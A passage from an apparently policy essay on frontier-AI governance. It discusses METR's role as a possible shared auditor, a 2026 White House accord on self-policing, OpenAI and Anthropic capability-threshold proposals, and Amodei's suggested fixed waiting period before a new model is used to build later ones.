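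By November, METR had reviewed some of both companies' work. In 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals, Alaga and Schuett wrote that it was apparently the only organisation able to act as a shared auditor. It now has some of the access the role would need, but neither company has agreed to stop when METR tells it to, or when METR finds a dangerous capability at the other company. An evaluator that can only publish its findings has to rely on public pressure, as in the voluntary version.

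The White House accord of 29 September is weaker on this point. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms include neither a capability that would trigger a halt nor an obligation to halt. Critics of voluntary commitments could fairly cite the accord as self-regulation in place of a possible law, though an administration so reluctant to restrain AI companies might not have passed one anyway.

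OpenAI's proposal that all leading developers show adequate safeguards before each new capability threshold contains a trigger and an implied duty to stop. The industry-wide recommendations in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy are similar. No government has adopted either.

In November, Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The wait would start once a developer had such a model, whether or not a test had found anything dangerous. Outsiders could check a fixed wait more easily than a judgement about risk, but it would end on schedule even if the safeguards were still missing.
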